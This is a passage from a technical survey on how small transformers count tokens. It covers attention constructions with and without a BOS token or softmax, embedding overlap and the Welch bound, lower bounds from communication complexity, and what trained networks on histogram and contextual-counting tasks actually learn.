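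To count up to 100, their softmax construction without normalization needs a $\gamma$ above 19,900, and the output has to magnify the position along the line by the same factor. On the arc, $\omega=0.001$ is small enough. The reading for 100 spaces is then

$$\frac{\sin(\arctan 0.1)}{0.001} \approx 99.504,$$

which rounds to 100, and the magnification is only 1,000. Normalization after attention can therefore make counting with softmax easier, even though it discards the vector's length. With a learned scale after the normalization, the largest weight vector has to grow in proportion to $n^{3/4}$, whereas softmax without normalization requires growth proportional to $n$. For attention without softmax, adding this normalization only makes matters worse, since exact counting with fixed weights is no longer possible.

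These requirements apply only to a network that outputs the count as a number. Shaffy and colleagues show that with argmax, all the weights can stay bounded as the length grows.

### A frequency for every token type

The second main construction by Behrens and colleagues uses softmax and no BOS token. It uses inventory-based counting, in which attention pools all tokens and the feed-forward layer has a unit for each token type to pick out the right count.

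All attention scores are equal, so softmax gives every position a weight of $1/n$. With orthonormal embeddings and no shared vector, attention returns

$$o_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j = \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{c_s}{n}\, e_s ,$$

where $c_s$ is the number of tokens of type $s$. This is a frequency vector, and it is identical at every position. The residual connection then adds the current token's embedding, $e_t$, which raises the component for type $t$ by one. The feed-forward layer has one hidden unit per token type, each with a bias of $-1$:

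$$h_s = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{c_s}{n} + \mathbb{I}[s=t] - 1\right).$$

For the current token's type, the added one and the bias cancel, which leaves $k/n$. The current token takes up at least one position, so every other type has a share below one. The hidden units for those other types are therefore negative before the maximum and zero afterwards.

At the second position of [A,B,D,D,B,B], where the current token is B, the values are:

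| Token type | After attention | After adding B | After the bias | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.833 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.667 | 0 |

At the third position, where the token is D, the attention output is the same, but only the hidden unit for D is active, with a value of 0.333. The output layer weights all hidden units equally, so it treats a value of 0.5 or 0.333 the same way whichever token type it belongs to. It then chooses a count by argmax, as in the BOS construction with softmax. Because the hidden units contain $k/n$ and not $k$, this choice is valid only for the sequence length the layer was built for.

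The attention does not have to be uniform. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* proves that $m$ hidden units are also enough for dot-product attention with softmax. If matching tokens have a score that is higher by $b$, the active hidden unit has the value

$$\frac{k\,e^{b}}{k\,e^{b} + n - k},$$

which still rises with $k$ and equals $k/n$ when $b=0$. For six tokens and counts of one, two and three, the values are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 at $b=0$. At $b=3$ they are 0.80, 0.91 and 0.95, and at $b=10$ all three exceed 0.999. The large score gap that makes the BOS weight so close to $1/(k+1)$ thus makes this encoding almost useless.

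### The histogram solution for query count

Theorem 4.1 of Yehudai et al. uses the same idea for query count. A transformer with one layer, one head and $d$ hidden units can solve the task if $d \ge m$. Attention is uniform, and the residual connection preserves the last token so the feed-forward layer can select its count.

An earlier version of the theorem required $d > 2m$, because it kept the histogram and the last token in separate halves of the vector. Let $u_s$ be the share of type $s$, and let $g_s$ be one if the last token is of type $s$ and zero otherwise. The hidden unit for type $s$ then computes

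$$\max\big(0,\; n\,u_s - B\,(1-g_s)\big)$$

for some large constant $B$. Choosing $B=n$ turns the second expression into $n(u_s + g_s - 1)$, which is $n$ times the value in the construction by Behrens and colleagues. It depends only on the sum $u_s + g_s$, so the histogram and the token can share the same coordinates, and $m$ dimensions are enough.

Yehudai and colleagues write the attention output as a sum of embeddings, with the counts as its components. Softmax attention returns the average, so the feed-forward weights have to include the factor $n$. They note that the construction works only for a fixed length. To extend it, they suggest adding positional encodings and a feed-forward step that computes a reciprocal.

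A frequency vector gives every position the counts of all token types, which is more than the histogram task requires. The most frequent element task uses these extra counts. For $d=m$, Yehudai and colleagues show that a feed-forward layer whose width grows as $m^2$ can find the largest component directly. With a counting direction, each position holds only the count of its own token, so finding the largest count would take a further step that compares positions.

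### One-hot over token types or over counts

In the six-token example, the hidden layer at a B is (0, 0.5, 0, 0). The one active unit identifies the token type, and its magnitude encodes the count. One-hot count features, such as Tracr's default encoding, also have a single active unit, but there the count determines which unit is active.

Two changes to the input [A,B,D,D,B,B] show how the encodings differ. If every B becomes a C, the count at the second position is still three. In the inventory-based network, the activity moves from the unit for B to the unit for C, but the one-hot count features don't change. If only the last B becomes an A, the count falls from three to two. In the inventory-based network, the unit for B stays active, but its value falls from 0.5 to 0.333. With one-hot count features, the activity moves from the feature for three to the feature for two.

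A unit can also depend on both a token's type and its count. When a RASP operation takes two categorical inputs, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues builds a hidden layer that encodes every pair of values. If the inputs were type and count, one unit would represent "B, three times", and replacing either value would switch it off.

### What each construction requires

The table gives the hidden width $p$ needed at a fixed input length and the value from which the network gets the count. It assumes orthonormal embeddings, except for CountAttend.

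| Construction | Dimension $d$ | Hidden width $p$ | Softmax | BOS token | Value that carries the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS weight, score gap of 1 | at least $m$ | 1 | yes | yes | $a_{\text{BOS}}(m-1)+1$ |
| Shared vector | at least $m$ | 1 | no | no | $k+1+n(m+2)$ |
| BOS token without softmax | at least $m$ | 1 | no | yes | $m+k+1$ |
| Frequency vector | at least $m$ | $m$ | yes | no | $k/n$ |
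| Histogram solution, Yehudai and colleagues | at least $m$ | $d$ | yes | no | $k/n$, multiplied by $n$ |
| CountAttend | any | $4n$ | yes | no, but a marker at the last position | about $1/k$ |

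## Counting when token types outnumber embedding dimensions

Orthonormal embeddings need at least as many dimensions as there are token types, but language models have far fewer. According to Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, the variants of BERT have vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, but the base model's embeddings have only 768 dimensions. When the number of token types $m$ exceeds the number of dimensions $d$, some embeddings must overlap (have a nonzero dot product), so part of one type's count appears in the reading for another.

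### How small the overlaps can be

Let every token type have an embedding $e_t$ of length one, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute dot product between two different embeddings. The Welch bound gives a minimum for $\mu$:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}} .$$

Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, prove the bound by adding up the squares of all $m^2$ dot products. The total is at least $m^2/d$ however the vectors are arranged. The products of vectors with themselves contribute $m$ to this total, so the other $m(m-1)$ squares average at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, and the largest of them must be at least the average.

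For 32 token types, the bound is 0.03 at $d=31$, 0.18 at $d=16$ and 0.31 at $d=8$. As $m$ grows with $d$ fixed, the bound approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a high-dimensional space has room for a very large number of nearly orthogonal vectors. For 30,000 types in 768 dimensions, it is only 0.036. Random vectors do somewhat worse, with a largest overlap typically of order $\sqrt{\log m/d}$, as Yehudai and colleagues show.

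Only some combinations of $m$ and $d$ allow an arrangement that reaches the bound. Three vectors in a plane reach it if they are 120° apart, with overlaps of −0.5. For four vectors in a plane, the bound is 0.58, but the best arrangement, with lines 45° apart, has a largest overlap of 0.71.

### How one count leaks into another

Those four vectors can serve as embeddings for the types A to D, at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Suppose attention adds up the embeddings in [A,B,D,D,B,B], and the network reads each type's count as the dot product of this sum with the type's own embedding:

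| Token type | True count | Reading | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.71 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3.71 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3.54 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1.29 | 1 |

The reading for B is too high because the single A overlaps with B by 0.71, and the reading for D is too low because A overlaps with D by −0.71. C does not occur at all, but its reading is higher than A's or D's because it overlaps with all five tokens that are B or D.

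Large overlaps do not cause errors if they are the same for every pair of types. If A, B and D are the only types, their embeddings can be 120° apart. Every non-matching token then lowers the reading by exactly 0.5, and a count of $k$ gives $k-(6-k)/2 = 1.5k-3$. The readings for counts of one, two and three are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, so the network only needs a different scale and offset to recover the counts. Errors come from overlaps that differ between pairs, because the reading then also depends on which other tokens are in the input.

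Most of the overlap between token embeddings in language models is harmless because it is common to all pairs, so it only shifts and rescales the readings at a fixed input length. Luisto measured the cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one, for all pairs of token embeddings in 13 models. In the uncased base version of BERT, it averages 0.44, twelve times the Welch bound, with a standard deviation of 0.098. The variation matters more than the average. If the deviations were independent, a hundred different non-matching tokens would shift a reading by about one count, which is enough to make rounding unreliable.

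### Rounding away small leaks

Counts are whole numbers, so a network can measure them with a small error and still give the right count. Behrens and colleagues use this in Proposition 4.4 to construct histogram networks with fewer embedding dimensions than token types.

Suppose each match adds one to the reading and each of the $n-k$ other tokens adds something between $-\mu$ and $\mu$. For $n=10$, a count of one gives a reading of at most $1+9\mu$, and a count of two gives at least $2-8\mu$. These ranges stay apart if $17\mu<1$. Larger counts leave fewer non-matching tokens, so this is the hardest pair to separate, and the general condition is

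$$\mu < \frac{1}{2n-3}.$$

Inserting this into the Welch bound gives a minimum number of dimensions:

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{m\,(2n-3)^2}{(2n-3)^2+m-1}.$$

For $m=32$ and $n=10$, the right-hand side is 28.9, so $d$ must be at least 29. Behrens and colleagues report minimum dimensions of 29 and 30 for different versions of the model. Adding a BOS token to the 32 ordinary types makes 33 embeddings, for which the formula gives a minimum of 30.

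Satisfying the Welch bound does not guarantee that an arrangement exists, and 29 dimensions are too few for 32 vectors with overlaps this small. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (2018) relates the best arrangement of $d+k$ vectors in $d$ dimensions to sets of lines in $k$ dimensions that all meet at the same angle. With three more vectors than dimensions, the relevant lines are the six diagonals of an icosahedron. They imply that the largest overlap among $m$ vectors must be at least $1/(0.539\,m-1)$. For $m=32$ this is 0.0615, which exceeds the tolerance of $1/17$, or 0.0588.

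Thirty dimensions are enough to meet the tolerance. Thirty vectors fit in 28 dimensions with overlaps of $\pm 1/19$, and two more, at right angles to each other and to the first 30, use the remaining two dimensions. With 29 dimensions, the rounding argument no longer guarantees correct counts, but a network might still count correctly because the tolerance assumes that the worst possible positive and negative leaks both occur.

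Saving two or three dimensions out of 32 is not much. The saving becomes much larger if the leak passes through two dot products. Suppose attention uses the dot product $e_t\cdot e_s$ directly as its weight, without softmax, and a hidden unit then reads the result along $e_t$. A non-matching token of type $s$ contributes

$$(e_t\cdot e_s)\,(e_t\cdot e_s) = (e_t\cdot e_s)^2 .$$

An overlap of 0.3 thus leaks only 0.09. Squares are also never negative, so the reading for a count of $k$ lies between $k$ and $k+(n-k)\mu^2$. Neighbouring counts remain separate if

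$$\mu < \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}, \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad d \;\ge\; \frac{m\,(n-1)}{m+n-2}.$$

This approach requires a wider feed-forward layer, with one hidden unit per token type, as in the frequency-vector construction. Scaling down the attention output relative to the token's own embedding keeps the units for other token types inactive.

For $m=32$ and $n=10$, the tolerance is $1/3$ and the formula gives $288/40 = 7.2$. Behrens and colleagues report this as 7, but it has to be rounded up to 8, because the Welch bound for 32 vectors in seven dimensions is 0.339, just above the tolerance. Fickus and Mixon list a set of 28 vectors in seven dimensions whose overlaps are all exactly $1/3$, but even that set would fail, because the overlaps must be strictly less than $1/3$.

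At $d=8$ the Welch bound is 0.311, so it no longer excludes a solution, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Fickus and Mixon state a condition that rules out equality in the bound for 32 real vectors in 8, 29 or 30 dimensions. Equality would require the square root of $d(m-1)/(m-d)$ to be an odd integer, and for $d=8$ it is 3.2. The firmest evidence is an explicit set of embeddings that Behrens and colleagues found for $d=12$. Its largest overlap is 0.299, which is below $1/3$, so twelve dimensions suffice for 32 token types and inputs of ten tokens.

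These savings shrink as inputs get longer. At $n=20$, the tolerance for a single leak is $1/37$. Even 31 dimensions are too few, since some pair of 32 vectors in 31 dimensions must overlap by at least $1/31$. With squared leaks, the minimum rises from 8 dimensions at $n=10$ to 13 at $n=20$ and 25 at $n=100$.

### Suppressing the leak with softmax

The attention that leaks to non-matching tokens shrinks exponentially as the score gap grows, so softmax can make it as small as required without changing the embeddings. When embeddings overlap, the gap varies between pairs of types. If the smallest gap is $g$ and the BOS token scores the same as a match, the BOS weight lies between $1/(k+1+(n-k)e^{-g})$ and $1/(k+1)$. The ranges for neighbouring counts do not overlap if $(n-1)e^{-g}<1$, which for ten tokens requires a gap above $\log 9\approx 2.2$. The embeddings only have to differ from each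 other, since a large enough factor in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can increase any score gap to this size.

Proposition 4.5 by Behrens and colleagues uses sharp softmax attention in this way. For $m=32$ they report seven dimensions, although the formula printed with the proposition gives eight. Here seven is in fact achievable:

- Five components, each 1 or −1, give each of the 32 token types its own binary code.
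- A sixth component is 1 for every ordinary token.
- A seventh component is 1 only for the BOS token, whose other components are zero.

Two identical codes have a dot product of 5, and two different codes have a dot product of at most 3. Multiplying these scores by 1.1 or more produces the required gap. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can pair the sixth component of an ordinary token with the seventh component of the BOS token, so that BOS gets the same score as a match. After attention, the seventh component of the residual stream contains the BOS weight. One hidden unit passes this weight on, and argmax selects the count.

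After scaling to length one, different binary codes overlap by as much as 0.6, far above the tolerance of $1/3$ without softmax. Replacing the five-component code with 32 points on a circle reduces the total to four dimensions. Neighbouring points are then 11.25° apart and overlap by 0.981, so the network has to multiply the scores by about 114 to create a gap of 2.2. The scaled binary codes need a factor of only 5.5. For 1,000 types on a circle, the factor exceeds 100,000. A network can therefore use fewer dimensions if its weights are larger, but the required weights grow steeply as the embeddings get closer together.

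CountAttend has the same tradeoff, since its score multiplier must grow as the embeddings overlap more. For unit-length embeddings with a largest overlap of $J$, the multiplier must be at least $\log(2n)/(1-J)$, so an overlap of 0.5 doubles the minimum compared with no overlap.

### Limits for the frequency vector and for sensitivity

Yehudai and colleagues study what a network with too few dimensions cannot do. Their Theorem 4.2 covers the histogram solution, which uses uniform attention. If $m\ge 2d$, then for any choice of embeddings, the count is wrong by at least $0.25\sqrt{n}$ on some inputs.

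The proof takes the two embeddings with the largest overlap, which by the Welch bound is at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$. Half of the input consists of one of these types and half of the other. Each of the $n/2$ non-matching tokens leaks the full overlap, so the error is at least

$$\frac{n}{2\sqrt{2d-1}} .$$

Yehudai and colleagues then set $n=d$, which gives an error of order $\sqrt{n}$. But for a fixed number of dimensions, the error grows in proportion to $n$. At $d=16$, it is 1.4 for 16 tokens and 9 for 100 tokens. When $n$ is much smaller than $d$, the expression can fall below one half, and $0.25\sqrt{n}$ is larger than the error the proof establishes. Rounding can remove the leak in that range, so the theorem does not contradict the constructions by Behrens and colleagues.

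It also applies to only one way of reading the frequency vector. With three token types whose embeddings are 120° apart, the readings are far from the true counts, but rescaling them and adding an offset recovers the counts.

Theorem 4.5 covers a wider class of networks, including ones with several layers. It assumes that moving an embedding by a distance $\delta$ changes the output by at most $K\delta$, for some constant $K$. The proof compares two inputs that end in the same token, which follows $N$ copies of itself in one input and $N$ copies of a different type in the other. The correct answers differ by $N$. If the two embeddings are close together, the outputs can differ only slightly, so at least one output must be wrong by nearly $N/2$.

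How close the nearest pair must be follows from a packing argument. If all embeddings lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, small balls around them have to fit into a slightly larger ball, so two embeddings are at most $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$ apart. The error on one of the two inputs is therefore at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{K R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

When $d$ is fixed, $m^{1/d}$ grows without limit as the vocabulary grows, so the theorem's second term goes to zero and the lower bound on the error approaches $N/2$. In their discussion of the theorem, Yehudai and colleagues instead write that $m^{1/d}$ approaches 1, which would make the second term huge and the theorem uninformative. Their conclusion that large vocabularies make counting harder is still right.

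Two points in a ball of radius $R$ are at most $2R$ apart, and the packing argument improves on this only when $m^{1/d}$ exceeds 2, which means $m>2^d$. The theorem therefore does not produce a threshold at $m=d$. For $d=16$, the packing argument helps only with more than 65,536 token types. Below this number, binary codes can still give every type a clearly different embedding. The error also depends on the factor $K$. With $K$ fixed, the error eventually grows with $N$ even for a small vocabulary, because the network has to output ever larger numbers. A network that chooses among count classes by argmax doesn't have to do this.

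Theorem 5.2 applies the same packing argument to the most frequent element task. The sensitivity $K$ of an exact network must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,(m^{1/d}-1)/R$. Larger embeddings can reduce the required sensitivity, so crowding again trades off against the size of the numbers inside the network.

### A communication bound for the most frequent element

In exact arithmetic, a single dimension could hold all the counts. For inputs of ten tokens, if the token types have the values 1, 11, 121 and so on, the counts are the base-11 digits of the sum of the input's values. With 32 types, however, the sum can take 111 bits to write down. A limit on the number of dimensions therefore has to account for numerical precision.

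Theorem 5.1 by Yehudai and colleagues does so. It states that a one-layer transformer with $H$ heads and $q$ bits of precision can find the largest count only if

$$d\,H\,q \;\ge\; c\,\min(m,n)$$

for some constant $c>0$, however large the feed-forward layer is. The quantity $\min(m,n)$ is the largest number of different tokens that can occur in one input.

The proof uses set disjointness, a standard problem in communication complexity. Alice and Bob each have a string of $N$ bits and want to know whether any position has a 1 in both strings. Any deterministic method that is always correct requires them to exchange at least $N$ bits. To turn their strings into an input for the transformer, Alice writes the token $s_j$ if she has a 1 in position $j$ and $y_j$ if she has a 0. Bob writes $s_j$ for a 1 and $z_j$ for a 0.

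If Alice has 101 and Bob has 011, the input is $[s_1,y_2,s_3,z_1,s_2,s_3]$. The token $s_3$ occurs twice because both have a 1 in the third position. Without a shared 1, every token would occur only once, so the largest count, 2 or 1, gives the answer to the disjointness problem. The network gives its output at an additional query token at the end, which both Alice and Bob know.

Alice and Bob can compute this output together without exchanging their tokens. For each head, Alice sends the part of the softmax denominator that comes from her half of the input, and Bob adds his part and sends back the total. Alice then sends her part of the weighted average, a vector of $d$ numbers, and Bob adds his own and runs the feed-forward layer. They exchange on the order of $dHq$ bits. If this were much less than $N$, they would have solved disjointness with fewer bits than it requires.

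Unlike Theorem 4.2, this result doesn't depend on how the network represents the counts. The attention output can carry only a limited amount of information, and no feed-forward layer can recover what is lost there. But the bound limits the product of dimensions, heads and bits, so it doesn't show that counting becomes impossible exactly when $m$ exceeds $d$. It also doesn't apply to query count, which CountAttend solves with any number of dimensions if the feed-forward layer is wide enough.

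Yehudai and colleagues also point out that, with two layers, the first can compute each token's own count and the second can attend to the largest. Each position then passes on only one count, so no position has to hold the whole histogram.

### Errors in trained networks

Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on query count, with $d$ of 16, 32 and 64, input lengths of 50, 100 and 200, and between 16 and 512 token types. The networks had a causal mask, learned positional embeddings and layer normalization. They trained each network on about 1.5 million random inputs over 3,000 steps and repeated every setting with five random seeds. The test inputs had the same length and vocabulary size as the training inputs.

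They measured the normalized error, which is the average absolute error divided by the expected count. A value of 0.1 means the answers are off by 10% of the expected count on average. Without the division, errors would appear to shrink for large vocabularies just because each token occurs less often. Their baseline was to guess $n/m$ for every input.

With few token types, the networks did much better than the baseline. Their error rose steadily with $m$ and reached the baseline once the vocabulary was sufficiently larger than $d$. More dimensions delayed the rise. In a separate comparison at $d=64$ and $n=100$, more layers and heads also delayed it, but every configuration eventually approached the baseline.

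In the abstract, Yehudai and colleagues describe these results more dramatically, as "a strict performance drop at the theoretical threshold", where $m$ equals $d$. The steady rise in their results section fits the geometry better. The embeddings can't all be orthogonal once $m$ exceeds $d$, but the smallest possible overlap increases from zero without a jump. For $d=64$, the Welch bound is zero at 64 types, 0.016 at 65, 0.089 at 128 and 0.117 at 512. Small overlaps need not change a rounded count.

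The experiments also don't establish that overlap causes the rise. Every vocabulary had the same number of training inputs, so each type served as the query about 96,000 times when $m=16$ but only 3,000 times when $m=512$. In addition, with 512 types and 50 tokens, the queried token usually occurs just once, so few training examples have higher counts.

Fewer dimensions can also make a solution harder to learn, even when one exists. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyzes a one-layer transformer that has to find an informative token among noisy ones and recall its label. Smaller embeddings let a network of a given size store more associations, but training then requires more examples. If counting behaves similarly, some networks with large vocabularies may have failed because they had too little training, not too few dimensions. Giving every token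 type the same number of training queries would help separate the two explanations.

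## What trained small transformers do on the histogram task

The constructions show which encodings of a count are possible, but training may find a different solution or none. Weiss and colleagues tested this in 2021 with their RASP programs. A program implies how many layers and heads are enough for a task, so they trained ordinary transformers of that size and checked whether the networks learned the task. They also compared the networks' attention patterns with the program's select operations.

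### Early comparisons with RASP programs

For the histogram task, Weiss and colleagues drew the length of each input uniformly from 0 to 100 and its tokens uniformly from 26 types. The embeddings had 256 dimensions and the feed-forward layer had 512 hidden units, both far more than the number of token types. They trained four networks of each size on 50,000 sequences.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Best accuracy | Average accuracy | Attention matches program |
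|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, BOS token | 1 | 1 | 100% | – | yes |
| Histogram, no BOS token | 1 | 2 | 99.97% | 99.9% | no |
| Histogram, no BOS token | 1 | 1 | – | 91.9% | – |
| Double histogram, BOS token | 2 | 2 | 99.58% | 99.0% | no |

With a BOS token, one head was enough, and each position attended to the matching tokens and to BOS, as in selector_width. Without a BOS token, the program needs two heads. The trained networks also did much better with two heads than with one, but their attention did not follow the program's two patterns.

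The networks with one head and no BOS token still counted correctly in most cases. Always guessing the most likely count for the input length would be right for about 27% of tokens. But random sampling keeps the counts low. In an input of 100 tokens, a token's count averages 4.8, and fewer than 1% of tokens have a count above ten. So even the perfect score with a BOS token mainly shows that the networks can count small numbers of tokens.

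The double histogram task asks, for each token, how many token types have the same count as that token. For "abbc" the answer is [2,1,1,2], because "a" and "c" both occur once and "b" is the only letter that occurs twice. The RASP program counts tokens in its first layer and compares the counts in its second. Networks with two layers of two heads averaged 99.0%, while networks with all four heads in a single layer averaged 83.5%. Again, the attention of the successful networks did not match the program.

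Weiss and colleagues then trained another two-layer network with an additional loss that penalized any difference between its attention weights and the program's. This network reached 99.9% accuracy and developed the expected patterns. A transformer can therefore implement the program, but the networks trained only to produce the correct outputs learned other solutions.

Results on the harder double-histogram task also depend heavily on the random seed. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) covers transformers whose components are restricted so that researchers can convert the networks into programs. Its best network for the histogram task made no errors on the test set. For double histograms, the share of sequences with every output correct ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across seeds.

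The sorting experiments by Weiss and colleagues gave an early sign of inventory-based counting. Their sorting program needs two layers, but networks with one layer and one head averaged 99.0%, with relatively uniform attention. Weiss and colleagues infer that these networks count how often each token type occurs and work out the sorted order from the counts. There were only 100 token types, so 512 hidden units were enough for one unit per type. The inputs also had a BOS token, which the networks could use to get the input length.

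In all these networks, the position that reports a count also holds the token being counted. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a two-layer network with one head that instead reads 16 tokens of 12 types and then writes the 16 counts one after another. In the first layer, the position responsible for the third count attends mainly to the third input token, and likewise for the others. The network apparently has to fetch each token before it can report that token's count. Only this first attention pattern was clear and consistent across runs, so it is still unclear how the network counts.

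### Accuracy across embedding dimensions and hidden widths

Behrens and colleagues varied the architecture to see which networks can learn the task. They trained one-layer networks over a grid of embedding dimensions $d$ and hidden widths $p$, with five runs for each combination. The main experiments in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* use $m=32$ token types and inputs of $n=10$ tokens.

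They repeated this for several ways of mixing information between positions. Some networks used attention, with or without softmax and with or without a BOS token. Others used fixed mixing, in which each position combines the others with learned weights that do not depend on the tokens. Fixed mixing is a useful control because its weights cannot reflect whether two tokens match. The network has to pool all tokens and leave the rest of the computation to the feed-forward layer, so it can only use inventory-based counting.

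When $d$ and $p$ were both at least 32, accuracy was close to 100% for every kind of mixing. As the constructions predict, attention that had a BOS token or lacked softmax needed only one or two hidden units in the feed-forward layer, while fixed mixing and attention with softmax but no BOS token needed about one per token type. With fewer than 32 dimensions, networks with both softmax and a BOS token were more robust than the others.

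These accuracies rule out some mechanisms. A network that succeeds with two hidden units cannot have a separate unit for each of 32 token types, and a network with fixed mixing cannot compare tokens before the feed-forward layer. But when a network has attention and both $d$ and $p$ are at least 32, either strategy would work, so high accuracy does not show which one the network uses.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy, because it can mean either that no solution exists at that size or that training failed to find one. Five runs reduce the risk of mistaking an unlucky seed for a real limit, but all five could miss a solution that exists.

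Behrens and colleagues also ran experiments with inputs of 5, 15 and 30 tokens. Each experiment again used a single length, so a token's share of the input still determined its count. These runs test whether the results depend on using ten-token inputs, but they don't test whether a trained network can handle a new length.

### What the inspections show

Behrens and colleagues examined the trained networks' attention weights to find out how the networks count. In one network with softmax and a BOS token ($d=45$, $p=2$, 99.9% accuracy), the attention weight on BOS at each position tracked the count of the token there, as relation-based counting requires.

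This observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the BOS weight would fall as the count rises even if the feed-forward layer ignored it. Whenever attention favours matching tokens, each additional match takes some attention away from BOS. The argument also depends on the small hidden width, because two hidden units are too few for the inventory-based construction. In a network with $p=32$, the same attention pattern would not show which construction the network uses.

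An intervention could show directly what the feed-forward layer reads. Suppose B occurs three times in one input and D occurs five times in another. A researcher could replace the BOS token's contribution to the residual stream at a B with its contribution at a D, leaving everything else at that position unchanged. If the layer reads the BOS weight, the answer at the B should change from 3 to 5, and the same should happen for any other pair of token types. If the layer reads the share of B's, the answer should stay close to 3.

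Behrens and colleagues did manipulate the input of the feed-forward layer, but in a different way. They bypassed attention, gave the trained layer artificial mixtures of token embeddings and recorded which count it predicted. In a real input of ten tokens, adding a B means removing some other token, so several shares always change together. An artificial mixture can change one share alone, so the prediction shows whether the layer responds to that share. This is causal evidence about the feed-forward layer, but it does not establish that attention produces such mixtures in practice, so one also has to inspect the attention weights.

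They also computed singular values, which show how many independent directions a weight matrix uses and how strongly. A feed-forward layer that reads a single number needs only one input direction, whereas a layer with a unit for each token type needs about 32. But for networks large enough for both strategies, the singular values did not show which one the network had learned. Such a network might combine the two, or it might have many active directions that contribute little to the answer. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to remove directions one at a time and measure the effect on accuracy.

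The errors of networks with few dimensions contain a further clue, since these networks tend to overcount. With a BOS token and softmax, overlapping embeddings would have this effect. Suppose a token occurs twice, and the input also contains two tokens of a similar type that each receive half as much attention as a match. The BOS weight is then

$$\frac{1}{1+2+2\cdot\tfrac12} = 0.25,$$

which is the value for a count of three. Without softmax, the leak that passes through two dot products is a square, so it can only raise the reading.

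Training can compensate for the average leak by moving the boundaries between counts. Errors should therefore occur mainly in inputs that contain an unusually similar pair of types, where the leak is larger than average and the count is too high. If the leak passed through only one dot product, it could also be negative, and undercounting should be common too. This explanation fits the overcounting, and a researcher could test it by checking whether errors are concentrated on the pairs of types with the largest overlaps.

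*Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* concludes from the inspections that both strategies form in practice. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) object that the study does not prove that the trained networks follow the proposed programs. The objection is strongest for large networks with attention, where both strategies fit. It is weaker for the network with two hidden units, and weakest for fixed mixing, where the architecture rules out relation-based counting.

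### Whether counting needs a BOS token

Weiss and colleagues write that counting requires an additional head if there is no neutral position, such as a BOS token. Behrens and colleagues write that a BOS token is not necessary, and they confirm this with single-head networks. The results are compatible because the input length varies in only one of the two sets of experiments.

A token's share of the sequence is enough to determine its count in the experiments by Behrens and colleagues, but not in the inputs used by Weiss and colleagues, where a share of 0.1 means a count of one at length 10 and ten at length 100.

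The one-head networks of Weiss and colleagues had 512 hidden units for 26 token types, so they did not fail for lack of hidden units. They must also have had some information about position, because networks with the same design learned to reverse sequences. A single head could therefore in principle provide both a token's share and the input length, but the feed-forward layer would then have to multiply the two, in effect. The average accuracy of 91.9% suggests that training found an approximation to this, although Weiss and colleagues did not report what the networks computed.

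At a fixed length, the hidden width determines whether softmax attention can do without a BOS token. In the grid by Behrens and colleagues, it can if the feed-forward layer has about one unit per token type, but not if the layer has only one or two units in total.

Providing a BOS token doesn't guarantee that training will give it the right amount of attention. Shaffy and colleagues trained their space-counting model with Adam, and in the version without layer normalization, the attention weight of the boundary symbol relative to one space lagged during training. The size of the weights did not hold the model back.

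They also trained a version with layer normalization after attention, using a different optimizer. When this model had to output a number, its weights grew with the maximum length. When it instead chose among count classes, the weights stayed bounded, but the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score shrank sharply. Trained networks thus show the same tradeoff between large weights and small differences as the constructions.

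### Counting within marked regions

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, trained transformers on a task that requires finding the relevant tokens before counting them. The input is a sequence of 0s and 1s with four regions enclosed in square brackets, and the network outputs the number of 1s in each region. All training inputs had 512 tokens. The networks had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which reads the encoder's output and reports the four counts. The encoder and decoder each had one layer and one attention head.

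The best networks came close to 100% accuracy, but only with a causal mask in the encoder. The histogram task doesn't need this mask, but here the order of the tokens determines which region a 1 belongs to, and the mask provides information about order. In the best network, each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. In the first region, it attends to a single opening bracket. In the second, it attends to two opening brackets and one closing bracket, so opening brackets make up two thirds of the average. Their share is 0.6 in the third region, 0.57 in the fourth, and always 0.5 between regions. The share therefore identifies the region, although the shares for different regions get closer together as the number of regions grows.

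The decoder then attends to the 1s with the right label and to the BOS token. Since Golkar and colleagues left the feed-forward layer out of the decoder, they could calculate how much each token contributes to the score of every possible count. The contributions of the 1s and the BOS token slope in opposite directions across the possible counts. As the number of 1s increases, attention shifts from the BOS token to the 1s, and the peak of the combined curve moves to a higher count. A formula with only these two contributions closely reproduced the network's output. The peak also widens as the count grows, so the network is less certain about large counts.

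Networks trained without a BOS token used other tokens as the fixed reference:

- In the best of these networks, the closing brackets played the role of the BOS token. Every training input had four of them, so their number was constant. The network still worked on inputs of 300 tokens but failed on inputs with three regions.
- Another network used the 0s. Their number is roughly half the input length, so it is nearly constant when the length is fixed. The network still worked with three regions but failed on inputs of 300 tokens.

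The size of the resulting error follows from the shares. If $k$ ones each receive one unit of attention and each closing bracket receives $r$ units, the brackets' share is $4r/(k+4r)$ with four regions. With three regions it is

$$\frac{3r}{k+3r} = \frac{4r}{\tfrac43 k+4r},$$

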